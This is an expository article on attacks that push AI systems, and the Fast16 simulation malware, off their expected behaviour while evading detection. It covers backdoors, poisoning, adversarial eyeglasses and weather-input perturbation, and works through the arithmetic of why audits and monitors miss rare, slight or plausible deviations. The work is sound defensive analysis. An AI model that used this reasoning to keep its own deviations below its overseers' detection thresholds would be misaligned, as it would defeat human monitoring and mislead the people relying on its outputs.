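# Minimal-divergence attacks on AI systems: errors small enough to go unnoticed and large enough to serve an attacker

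## What counts as a small deviation, and how monitoring looks for one

A minimal-divergence attack moves an AI system's behaviour away from what its owner expects, by enough to serve the attacker but too little for anyone to notice. The targets are systems that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, such as image classifiers, face-recognition systems, weather models and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Because nobody wrote down what such a system should answer in every case, its owner judges it largely by watching what it does. An attacker who keeps the system's behaviour close to normal therefore has a fair chance of escaping notice.

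Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi described this kind of attack in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019). They wrote that earlier cyber-attacks mostly stole data or broke systems, whereas attacks on AI aim to control the system, which keeps running but behaves differently. A skilful attack may produce only "a minimal divergence between the actual and the expected behaviour", too small to notice but large enough for the attacker's purpose.

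This claim is about what can happen, so one genuine case would establish it. It leaves open how often such attacks succeed and against what kind of monitoring. Those questions are more useful, but answering them requires more precise terms than the 2019 article supplies.

### How an attacker changes what a system does

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, without changing the model, to get the answer they want. In a well-known demonstration, researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle.

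Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants false or crafted material in a model's training data and the model learns the error. Taddeo and colleagues give one example of a drug-dosage system that recommends wrong doses after such tampering.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Poisoning the training data is one way to install a backdoor. For example, researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a training set and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model then classified any stop sign with that sticker as a speed-limit sign. An attacker with access to a finished model can also edit its parameters directly, or add a small malicious sub-network that responds only to the trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards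 agency NIST, sets out a full taxonomy of attacks.

### Why such attacks might escape notice

Taddeo and colleagues give three reasons, one of which is opacity. AI systems are networked and adaptive, and their internal processes are hard to explain, so an investigator examining an odd output may be unable to tell what produced it or whether an attack contributed to it.

Another is dormancy. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. Its owner can test it on a validation set (inputs used to check that the model works properly) and see excellent results because the set doesn't contain the trigger. Those results are therefore no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

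They also point to the number of possible inputs, since proving by testing that a system withstands every small disturbance would mean trying each one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has roughly 150,000 colour values. If each can move by up to eight levels in either direction, the number of variants has more than 185,000 digits. Testing them all is impossible, though this does not rule out every guarantee. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, mention a defence that approximates all the outputs an attacker can reach with changes below a set size, without trying each change. It did not scale to large datasets.

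All three are good reasons to distrust a test done before deployment, but weaker reasons to think that a monitor will miss an attack under way. A monitor here is any procedure, automatic or human, that watches a running system and can raise an alert. It may detect a deviation even when opacity makes the cause hard to find. Whether it does depends on how large the deviation is, how often it occurs and what the monitor compares it with.

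### Input, output and gain

"Small" can describe the change to the input, the change to the output, or the attacker's gain, and discussions of AI attacks often conflate the three.

Most of the technical literature on adversarial examples minimises the change to the input. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, give the standard formulation, in which an attacker with a model f and an input x looks for an input x′ = x + δ, with δ as small as possible, such that f(x′) differs from f(x). The formula places no limit on how much the output changes, so a change to a photograph that is too small for a person to see may make a model name a different person.

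The 2019 claim, by contrast, is about behaviour, meaning the system's outputs. Neither quantity determines how much an attacker gains. Misidentifying someone in a holiday album gains an attacker nothing, but the same error at a laboratory door could let them in. The gain is large relative to the change in output when a decision depends on one answer, or when a small bias recurs across very many answers and the attacker benefits from the total. These two situations call for different attacks, and a defender's chances differ greatly between them.

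### Slight, rare and plausible deviations

A change in outputs can be small in three ways. It is slight if each output moves only a little, rare if few outputs change, however much those few do, and plausible if the changed output looks like a normal one. An attack can combine these. Any check that looks at one output at a time will miss a slight deviation, but the deviation accumulates in the average. A rare deviation barely changes the average and may never appear in a sample. A reviewer can miss a plausible deviation if they don't have the correct answer to compare it with.

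Taddeo and colleagues illustrate their claim with an example that shows why the distinction matters. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues made eyeglass frames that fool face-recognition systems. They photographed a wearer 30 to 50 times, then coloured the frames by gradient descent, a method that repeats small adjustments in whichever direction most improves a score. The score rose with the target's probability across all the photographs when the aim was impersonation, and as the probability of the wearer's true identity fell when the aim was to avoid recognition. Other terms penalised abrupt changes of colour and colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The team printed the pattern on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck it on real frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. The method assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the system's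 internals.

Three of the researchers wore the frames and dodged recognition in 80% to 100% of images, though the 80% result required larger and more conspicuous frames. When they tried to impersonate specific people, the system gave the target's name in 88% to 100% of images for four of the six pairings of wearer and target, but in only about 16% for the other two. Operators can require a minimum confidence before they accept a match. With such a threshold, the success rates of both weak impersonations dropped to zero, while two of the strong ones stayed at 100%.

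The same two models correctly identified 97.43% and 96.75% of ordinary test images. Suppose the more accurate one controls entry to a building and makes 4,000 identifications a day. It will make about 103 mistakes a day on average, and the count will typically vary by about ten from day to day by chance. An intruder who gets in twice adds two mistakes. Each time, the system has completely misidentified him as someone else, but nobody could detect two extra mistakes from the daily count.

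The eyeglasses example therefore shows a deviation that is rare and plausible rather than slight. It is plausible because the log records the name of someone authorized to be there. The access-control part of the example is also conjecture. Taddeo and colleagues write that a similar attack could "arguably" let an intruder in without an alert, but the 2016 experiments included no guard, log or alarm.

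The experiments also show that a change to the input can be large and still look innocent. When Sharif and colleagues edited digital images directly, changing the face pixels by an average of 1.7 colour levels fooled the system every time. Changes that small would not survive in the physical world, because printing and scanning a pattern introduces an average error of 22.9 levels. A physical attack therefore needed a visible change that people would not find suspicious. The 2016 team admitted that they had not tested this on people. The 2018 follow-up did, using eyeglass frames generated by a neural network that had learned to imitate real designs. Onlookers found the most inconspicuous 30% of these frames no odder than the top half of genuine ones. About five pairs were enough for roughly 90% of people to evade recognition, though if many people used the attack at once, it would no longer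 be rare and would begin to show in the totals.

Researchers have often asserted that an attack is hard to notice without testing it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hide and Seek* by rebuilding 20 published attacks on image classifiers and collecting 1,526 questionnaire responses from senior and graduate computer-science students, each of whom inspected 20 images or pairs of images. One group saw the altered image beside its original, another had only a few clean samples from the same collection for comparison, and the last had nothing to compare with.

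| What the reviewer had for comparison | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | 75.9% | 5.23% |
| Sample images from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.46% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.70% |

Most of the attacks were not stealthy. People detected even the noise-based adversarial examples about half the time or more, although these alter each pixel only a little and were designed to be imperceptible. People without samples for comparison caught slightly more altered images than people with samples, but only because they were more suspicious of every image, and their false alarms nearly doubled.

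One attack used a photo filter as its backdoor trigger. Reviewers flagged the filtered images 98.6% of the time when they saw them beside the originals, and 33% to 39% of the time when they didn't. The filter heavily changes the whole picture, but the result still looks like an ordinary filtered photograph. Liu and colleagues also computed 24 measures of image similarity and quality, some of them designed to mimic human vision. Across all the attacks, many of these measures closely tracked what people noticed in the side-by-side test, but none did so more than moderately in the other two tests.

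The study covers older image attacks, many of the images were tiny, and the participants knew to look for tampering. Someone doing their normal job would presumably catch less. The study still shows that a claim of stealth needs to be tested, and that the result depends heavily on what the reviewer has available.

### Four standards of correctness

Judging an output wrong requires a standard to compare it with, such as a written specification, a known true answer, a reference system or a person's judgement. For open-ended answers from an opaque system, all four may be unavailable.

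Anyone can check a payslip against the payroll program's specification, but no document lists the acceptable summaries of a contract. An owner can still specify that an AI system replies promptly and without an error code, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that standard production monitoring measures this through error rates, response times and availability. A system can pass on all three while consistently giving one group of users wrong answers. Of the verifiable public incidents the paper analysed, 53% were silent. The true share may well be higher, because the count excludes failures that nobody discovered.

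The correct answers needed to measure a model's accuracy often arrive late. A model that predicts events years ahead can't be scored until those years have passed, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that the answers may never become available. Owners then rely on substitute measures that they can compute immediately, but these can be misleading. In experiments for *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), language models became less accurate after a switch to keeping the full dialogue in their input, while scores for the coherence and stability of their answers rose. An owner who watched coherence would have concluded that the models were improving. The reported effects ranged from +0.31 to +0.46 on Cliff's delta, a scale from −1 to +1. A value of +0.46 means that a score from after the switch was higher than one from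 before it 46 percentage points more often than it was lower. None of the early-warning tests in the paper succeeded. The models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout, are now old, and the exact effect sizes may not carry over to newer ones.

A reference system helps where two systems ought to agree exactly. Two language models will answer an open question in different words, and both may be right. A single model can differ from itself on a second run, since it usually picks its words partly at random. A copy that someone made after a poisoning carries the same fault as the original and will agree with it. (The remedy that Taddeo and colleagues propose, constant comparison with a control copy kept in controlled conditions, rests on this standard.)

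The remaining check is human review, but reviewers in the image study did worse without the original, and a free-form answer usually has no original. People also often ask a question because they do not know the answer. NIST's work suggests that practitioners have not settled these matters. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the gaps, barriers and open questions that emerged from three workshops NIST held with practitioners in 2025 and from a literature review.

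### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose now that a standard does exist and that the defender can score outputs against it. How many must he look at?

One kind of small deviation is a rare error, which random audits can easily miss. Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers a day, an attacker alters 10 of them, and the owner audits 200 at random. Each audited answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being altered, so the chance of drawing at least one altered answer is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200, or about 2% a day. On average, it takes about 50 days before an audit even includes an altered answer. To have a 95% chance of drawing one on a given day, the owner would need to audit about 26,000 answers.

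The auditor then has to recognise the deviation. The image study's figures for reviewers with sample images give a rough idea of how often that would happen, though nobody has shown that they hold for text. At 62.2% detection, the wait grows to about 80 days. If auditors also raise an alert 12.46% of the time when nothing is wrong, the same 200 daily audits produce about 25 false alarms a day. Investigators would have to work through some 2,000 false leads for each real one, and they would probably stop paying attention before they found it.

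Slight errors behave differently. Suppose each answer gets a numerical score, and the attack lowers every score by 0.05 standard deviations, a twentieth of the ordinary spread between one answer and the next. No single answer looks odd. But the average of n scores has a spread of only 1/√n standard deviations, so with enough answers the shift stands out. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% the alert threshold, the deviation at which the monitor raises an alert, must sit 3.09 spreads below the normal average. For a 90% chance of detection the shifted average must lie another 1.28 spreads beyond that. This gives

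n = (3.09 + 1.28)² / 0.05² ≈ 7,600 outputs.

Scoring 7,600 answers takes under two hours if a computer can score every answer, but 38 days if people must score them at 200 a day. Detecting a shift half as large requires four times as many answers.

This formula is based on a general measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how much evidence one output gives, on average, that it came from the altered system rather than the normal one. If the altered system produces output x with probability Q(x) and the normal system with probability P(x), the divergence is the sum over all outputs of Q(x) · log(Q(x)/P(x)). It is zero when the two systems produce the same outputs equally often. For a shift of d standard deviations in a bell-shaped score, it equals d²/2, here 0.00125. Evidence from independent outputs adds up, so 7,600 of them give about 9.5 units. For the best possible test with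 a fixed chance of missing the attack, the false-alarm rate falls roughly as e^(−nD), where n is the number of outputs and D is the divergence per output. An attacker who halves D therefore roughly doubles the number of outputs a defender needs, even with the best possible test.

The measure can also miss plausible deviations. Suppose an attacker makes an access system accept one intruder and reject one employee. The daily totals of "accept" and "reject" are unchanged, so the divergence between the two streams of outputs is zero. To detect the attack, a monitor would have to compare each decision with the face in front of the camera.

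This assumes that the defender knows the normal average exactly. If he has to estimate it from an equally large sample of clean outputs, each sample must contain about 15,300 outputs. A bigger problem is that the normal average changes over time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a running statistic that triggers an alarm when it first crosses a threshold, which is set to limit false alarms under normal conditions. The paper lists new kinds of prompts, new users, changed source documents and model updates as causes of shifts in those conditions. If the normal average varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same size as the shift the attack causes, the threshold must be 0.155 from the centre to keep false alarms at 0.1%. An attack that moves the average by 0.05 will then cross the threshold on about 2% of days instead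 of 90%. Scoring more answers does not help, because the uncertainty now comes from the daily variation rather than the sample. Averaging over about 19 days restores the 90% detection rate if each day's variation is independent, but not if the drift persists, as it does after a model update.

In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), healthy training runs of a small language model differed from one another by more than the noise within any one run. Alarms set at 12 to 20 standard deviations of that noise should practically never go off by chance, but they went off on a healthy run in all three trials. Even when an alarm detects a real change, someone still has to find out whether an attack caused it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), whose test data compared mostly harmful prompts with a harmless baseline, acknowledges that its alarm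 responds to a changed mix of inputs as well as to changed wording.

Detection also takes time, and an attacker keeps whatever they gain before the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a limited number of human labels with the judgements of a second model. In its question-answering test, the error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280, and the alarm came about 220 steps later, at about step 500. The method it was meant to improve on raised the alarm at about step 530. The test permitted a false-alarm rate of 15%, far looser than the 0.1% assumed above.

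If auditors randomly select 200 of every 100,000 answers, each altered answer has a 0.2% chance of being audited, whether the attacker makes his alterations in a day or over a year. His overall risk of being audited therefore depends on how many altered answers he needs in total.

| Altered answers the attacker needs in total | Chance that an audit draws at least one | Chance that a reviewer also recognises one (at 62.2%) |
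|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 18% | 12% |
| 500 | 63% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 71% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Monitoring the average instead of drawing samples is not a practical way to catch the attacker in the first row of the table. Ten altered answers in 100,000, each off by three standard deviations, move the average by only 0.0003 standard deviations. By the formula above, detecting that shift takes about 212 million outputs, or nearly six years of traffic. Searching for individual outliers would work much better, unless the altered answers are also plausible.

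Grosse and colleagues found the same limit from the defender's side in 2017. Their statistical tests could confidently distinguish a batch of about 50 adversarial examples from ordinary data, but they could not identify which inputs had been altered, and their confidence fell as the altered inputs became fewer. To detect single inputs, the team had to train the model itself to recognise adversarial examples, and they noted that newer attacks had since got past their approach. If the baseline is stable, a defender therefore has far more to measure when an attacker must bias thousands of answers than when the attacker needs only ten, or one.

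## Fast16: malware that falsified engineering simulations

Fast16 was malware, with parts dating from about 2005, that altered the results of engineering simulations while they ran. It involved no AI, but it is a relevant precedent because somebody built it for real use, to make a working system give wrong answers. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), a report by the security company's research team SentinelLABS, first described it publicly in April. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) followed in May with a closer analysis of what it did to the calculations.

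The simulations Fast16 falsified predict how structures and materials behave under extreme force, as in a car crash or an explosion. Engineers rely on them when a physical test would be expensive, dangerous or impossible to hide. A false result can lead them to build a faulty design or abandon a sound one.

### When it interfered

The core of fast16 was a driver, which runs with the operating system's own privileges. It altered certain programs as Windows read them from disk into memory. An engineer checking the model or the input data would have found no mistake, because the fault was in the running code.

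The driver had 101 rules, each matching a short pattern of machine code. Most of the code it changed or inserted only redirected the program, but one inserted block rescaled the program's internal numbers. When SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period for these patterns, fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. Symantec later confirmed two targets, the simulation packages LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and found that the rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of one of these packages, so the attackers had apparently followed their victims' software updates for years.

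Even in the programs it targeted, Fast16 left most work unaffected. According to Symantec, it tampered only with full-scale simulations of blasts and detonations. Two of its three methods first checked that the user had selected a model for explosives or a related gas model, then did nothing until a simulated quantity had grown to a set multiple of its starting value. A simulated car crash would have given correct results, and so, presumably, would the small trial problems that engineers use to check an installation. Testing an AI model on a validation set misses a backdoor for the same reason, because the tests don't meet the conditions that trigger it.

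*Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), Reversemode's independent analysis of the code, reconstructs how those two methods then phased in the error. Below a first threshold, the code left the true value unchanged. Between the first and second thresholds, it reduced the value linearly, and beyond the second it held the reduction at a fixed level. It calculated both thresholds only once, from the highest value the simulation had reached by then. The resulting curve bends where an accurate one would not, but it has no sudden jump to attract attention.

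The other, cruder method cut the output to a tenth of its value in a single step. It did nothing the first and sixteenth times the program reached the altered code, and Symantec does not explain why.

### How large the errors were

SentinelOne wrote of "small but systematic errors", and a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) called fast16 "the most subtle form of sabotage" yet seen in real malware. Nobody had yet established which quantities the code changed, so the size of the errors was unknown. Symantec's figures are much larger than those descriptions suggest.

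| Method | How the error began | Level to which the output fell |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | At once | 10% of the true value |
| Slope, for LS-DYNA | Gradually | 1% |
| Slope, for AUTODYN | Gradually | 42%, 10% or 8%, depending on the version |

These are the end points of the two gradual methods, and a simulation did not necessarily reach them. In Symantec's test of the LS-DYNA method, the simulation went about a tenth of the way along the slope. If the slope were a straight line from 100% to 1%, the output would be about 90% of its true value at that point. A simulation that went further would have been off by much more.

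Even a 10% error is not small in simulation software, because the same program with the same input should give practically the same numbers every time, which leaves very little ordinary variation to mask the error. The deviation was rare, because it affected only certain simulations, and it was phased in.

Symantec thinks that the graphs might have looked plausible to a layman, but that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies. The malware falsified single output values and let the program calculate everything else, so physically related quantities could stop agreeing. Checking whether they agreed might have exposed the error without a second computer.

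Symantec also points to two hints that users noticed something. One group of rules targets an older version of the software, but the attackers seem to have added it after a group for a newer version. Perhaps a user who got strange results went back to the older release, and the attackers then targeted that one too. The other hint is that the rules cover up to ten versions, which implies that users changed software fairly often.

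This evidence is weak. The attackers may not have written the rules in the order they appear, a second team may have been running the older release all along, and engineers update software for ordinary reasons. Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal and says that how users reacted "remains unclear".

If Symantec's guess is right, though, the victims noticed something was wrong and blamed the software version. Fast16's errors may not have needed to go unnoticed, since an error can still serve the attacker if people notice it but blame the wrong cause.

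### A second computer with the same fault

SentinelOne points out that an engineer who doubts a result could defeat this kind of sabotage by repeating the calculation on an uninfected machine. Fast16 made this harder by copying itself to other computers on the same network, where it would falsify the repeat calculation in the same way.

Infecting the second machine makes a good check misleading. If the second machine is clean, agreement is strong evidence that the first result is right, since a falsified result would almost certainly fail to match. If both machines carry the malware, they agree whether the result is right or wrong, so their agreement is not evidence of either. The engineer doesn't know this, so they become more confident in the result and drop a doubt that might have led to a proper investigation.

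SentinelLABS inferred this purpose from the code, and no document from the attackers confirms it. The attackers may have spread the malware only to reach the machines that ran the simulations. Either way, the effect on a repeat calculation would have been the same.

The check would still have worked on a computer that had never joined the network. A different simulation package, or a version that the rules didn't cover, would also have given an independent answer. Symantec found that the malware was built to stay within the local network, so a calculation at an outside laboratory would probably have exposed it. Comparing an AI system with a second copy likewise works only if the attacker cannot reach both.

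To avoid detection, the malware also checked the computer for 18 security products before spreading, and stopped if it found any of them. On the machines where it did run, the engineers' own judgement may have been the only safeguard against using a false result.

Symantec recommends that organisations worried about similar malware regularly list every driver on every machine and investigate any that are unsigned or unfamiliar. This check would catch the malware however convincing its false results were. The check has no direct counterpart for a model that has learned an error from poisoned data, because such a model contains no foreign program to find.

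### Who built it, against whom, and with what effect

Nobody has publicly established who built fast16. Its name appears in a collection of US National Security Agency tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. One file lists drivers that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer, to help them avoid clashes with other hacking operations. The entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". SecurityWeek reports that the malware "may have been developed by the United States", and Schneier on Security calls it "probably US in origin". The entry shows that the agency knew of fast16 and wanted its operators to leave it alone, but the agency might have written the same note about an ally's program.

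The victims' identity is also uncertain. Symantec concluded that the attackers were almost certainly sabotaging nuclear weapons research. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) says nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran. But the physicist David Albright, quoted in the article, says that although the evidence points to Iran, he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

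Accounts differ on whether fast16 predates Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and by how much. SentinelOne puts fast16 at least five years earlier and Symantec about two years earlier, while Zero Day describes them as contemporaries.

The most important unknown is how fast16 made the simulation results look to engineers. Reversemode guessed that it made a material look stronger than it was, so that whatever the engineers built would fail early. According to Zero Day, it made tests look less successful than they were, to cause confusion and slow the programme down. In Symantec's test, the simulated material compressed more than it should have, but the company leaves open whether users saw false successes, false failures or mere anomalies.

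These aims call for different degrees of secrecy. If the attackers wanted a faulty device, the engineers had to trust the false results until somebody built it. If they wanted delay, the engineers could know for months that something was wrong, as long as they didn't find the cause. No public evidence links a failed device or an abandoned design to fast16, so its effectiveness is unknown.

### Whether real attackers need to be subtle

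Several researchers have argued that attackers rarely have a use for small deviations. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only through changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice, and found no compelling example.

Most of their counterexamples involve easier methods. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can knock over the stop sign, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright checks, and their viewers will put up with it. An intruder who must pass both a face-recognition system and a human guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to the eyeglasses that Sharif and colleagues made, since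 the disguise could fool both. Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to change anything, because any system with a known error rate will eventually get an ordinary input wrong.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues studied what attackers do in practice. The title refers to methods like the gradient descent used to colour the eyeglass frames. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

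They also obtained data from a cybersecurity company's phishing detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks phishers have known for decades.

A 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector supports the same point. The teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The contest ranked teams by how few attempts they sent to the detector. The winners needed 320 but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. For a criminal whose time costs money, the third-placed team's approach may well be cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the cheapest route to their goal, and that research on these attacks seldom accounts for human effort.

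Later work has not overturned this. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) argues that phishers adapt their pages to machine-learning detectors, but through their expertise in phishing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it does not add an independent search.

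Gilmer and colleagues were writing about changes to a model's input, whereas fast16 left the input alone and falsified the output, but their point about the effort of hiding an attack still applies. Someone who knocks over a stop sign to cause a crash has no need to hide it, because the crash will have happened by the time anyone notices. Hiding an error is worth the effort when the victim could otherwise stop or reverse the attacker's gain. Gilmer and colleagues partly allow for this, accepting that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer.

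Some real attackers do need to conceal what they do to a system's behaviour. The builders of fast16 did, because engineers who found the malware could have ended the sabotage by cleaning their machines and repeating the work. A company that secretly bends a shopping assistant towards its own products would have a similar reason to stay hidden. But fast16 also supports the argument about cost, since its builders put their effort into making the errors rare and the cause hard to find, rather than keeping the errors small.

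Fast16 is stronger evidence against the argument from missing incidents. A database can include only incidents that somebody has noticed and understood. Someone uploaded the main fast16 file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, nearly ten years before the 2026 report. When SentinelLABS published the report, only one product flagged the file, and with limited confidence. A SentinelLABS researcher said on the podcast *What's Up with Tech?* that several experienced analysts had examined the malware and none could tell what it did, so he shelved it for a time. A search of public records for this kind of sabotage in 2023 would have missed a case that was already about 18 years old.

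A lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks designed to stay hidden are rare. It would be stronger evidence that phishing is rare, because phishing victims tend to discover their losses. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly concede that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

One case is also weak evidence of how common such attacks are. The builders of fast16 knew the code of up to ten software versions and the physics of the simulations, and they needed a way into the target's network. Most criminals have neither those resources nor a goal that would justify the expense.

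## False weather forecasts from altered satellite data

Unlike Fast16's builders, someone who wants to falsify a weather forecast may not need access to the victim's computers, because the data come from satellites, aircraft, ships and ground stations operated by many countries and organisations. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested such an attack on GenCast, a Google model that they considered the best AI weather model at the time. With changes much smaller than the ordinary error in weather data, they made GenCast forecast nonexistent storms and miss real ones.

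### From scattered measurements to a forecast

A global weather model works on a grid of points covering the Earth. Each point holds values for temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities, many of them at several heights. In these experiments the points were one degree apart, so the grid had 65,160 points and more than five million values for each moment.

Forecasters estimate those values from nearby readings, because a satellite or weather station rarely takes a reading exactly at a grid point. This process is called data assimilation. Forecasters start with a short-range forecast based on the previous grid and adjust the grid values repeatedly until they are a good compromise between that forecast and the new readings. If a thermometer reads 12°C where the short-range forecast gave 10°C, the grid gets a value in between, depending on how much forecasters trust each source. The grid's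 mismatch with the readings is called the observation error, and its mismatch with the short-range forecast is called the background error.

Every grid contains some error, and forecasters expect it. Their quality checks compare each reading with its neighbours, earlier readings and the best available estimate. These checks remove large errors but have to let small discrepancies through, because unaltered readings contain many of them. An attacker can hide changes among those discrepancies.

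Nearly a hundred satellites supply about 90% of the data used in weather forecasts. Their operators include the United States, China, India, Japan and the European Union. Imgrund and colleagues imagine an attacker who controls one of these satellites, either because the attacker broke into it or its ground station or because the attacker's own government runs it.

### How the attack chooses its changes

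GenCast takes two weather grids, 12 hours apart, and predicts the next one. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in 40 steps, guided by the two known grids, until the predicted grid remains. It then treats that grid as known and predicts the one after it. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, so forecasters run the model several times and compare the results of these runs, which together are called an ensemble.

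The attacker first picks a place and a quantity. For example, the goal might be to maximise the lowest wind speed forecast anywhere around London two days from now. For each of the roughly ten million values in the two starting grids, the attacker then calculates whether a nudge up or down would move the forecast towards that goal. Sharif and colleagues used the same gradient method to colour their eyeglass frames. The attacker nudges all the values, recalculates, and repeats this 50 times.

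After each round, the attack subtracts the average change for each quantity, so that temperatures, for example, are no warmer overall than before. If the changes to a quantity vary by more than a set limit, it also shrinks them all in proportion. The resulting changes have zero mean and a tiny variance, like a little extra measurement noise.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they all push the forecast in the same direction, whereas random errors mostly cancel out. In the simplest case, where every value influences the forecast equally, ten million coordinated changes have about 3,000 times the effect of ten million random ones of the same size.

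The main difficulty was that tracing influence back through 40 noise-removal steps for each of four 12-hour predictions would have taken far too much computing. The team replaced the 40 steps with two, one from the noisier half of the process and one from the cleaner half, and drew a new pair in every round. Earlier attacks on image generators and robot controllers had used a single step. With a single step, the team's attack lost 41% of its effect on wind and 66% of its effect on rain.

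### Storms added and storms removed

For the main experiment, the team drew 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and gave each a random date in 2022. They altered the grids two days ahead and took the median forecast of a five-member ensemble. They defined extreme weather as the largest departure from normal in each year of the historical record. An attack succeeded if it moved the forecast by more than 99% of those departures, averaged over the globe.

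| Quantity | Noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | Average change in the forecast at the maximum increase of 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s over 12 hours |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6°C |
| Rain | below 0.05% | +221 mm in 12 hours |

The percentages are relative to the normal spread of the background error, which the team estimated from GenCast's 12-hour forecasts. The team reasoned that one satellite in a hundred accounts for about 1% of the observation error on average, then lowered the maximum to 0.25% of the background error to be cautious.

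Imgrund and colleagues describe the attack differently in the abstract, where they write that it changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. This suggests that an attacker alters fewer than one reading in a thousand. But in the experiments, they varied the amount of noise without counting altered measurements, and the attack could spread the noise over every point on the grid. In the terms used earlier, they tested a slight change to the input rather than a rare one.

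The team also tried to hide three real events by adding the maximum noise two and a half days before each peak. Cyclone Amphan struck India and Bangladesh in 2020, and GenCast correctly predicted its heavy rain from the unaltered data. With the altered data, the predicted rain vanished from the target region. The forecast maps for the days in between made this believable by showing the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land.

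For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack lowered the forecast wind at the real landfall site, near New Orleans, and raised it at another site. The forecast track moved to the second site. The team traced the track by following the point of lowest air pressure, which the attack had not targeted, so the altered wind and pressure forecasts were at least consistent about the storm's path.

The attack worked less well in the third case, the European heat wave of 2006. It removed the heat from the forecast, but predicted temperatures on land around the North Sea fell to an unnatural 5–10°C because the attack made them as low as it could. The team suggest aiming for a specific temperature instead. An attacker inventing extreme weather would also need to limit the change, since a forecast 25°C above normal would attract attention anywhere.

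The team chose these single examples, so they don't show how often concealment works. Later work also raises doubts about how natural such forecasts look in detail. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, attacked GraphCast, another AI weather model, on a grid four times finer in each direction. They could control a cyclone's track, but standard attacks failed to produce realistic changes in temperature and wind from one point to the next. A forecaster could perhaps look for this flaw, but such models blur fine detail even without an attack, so a blurred cyclone is only weak evidence of tampering.

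A tiny change to GenCast's input therefore changes its forecast a great deal. The altered forecast puts a hurricane over a different city, and anyone who had both forecasts would see the difference at once. But the forecaster has only the altered one, which shows a kind of weather that really occurs. The error becomes clear when the weather arrives two days later, and by then a city may have evacuated unnecessarily or failed to evacuate. Even a large error would not reveal an attack, because forecasts from unaltered data also go wrong.

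### Looking for the extra noise

The attack adds noise to the grid, so a defender could try to measure the total noise. Imgrund and colleagues tested this with a chi-square test of variance, which adds up the squared errors and checks whether the sum is larger than chance would explain. They assumed that the normal amount of noise never changes and that the defender knows it exactly, which is an advantage no real forecaster has. For each attack, they used the smallest noise increase that would produce an extreme forecast.

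| Attack | Detected, wind | Detected, temperature | Detected, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM (built for image generators) | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker (built for robot controllers) | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The team conclude that statistical detection is not viable, but this is probably too strong, partly because they do not state the test's false-alarm rate. Extra noise can only make this test more likely to raise an alarm, so if they used one threshold throughout, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.20%, the lowest figure in the table. With two grids a day, that is at most one or two false alarms a year.

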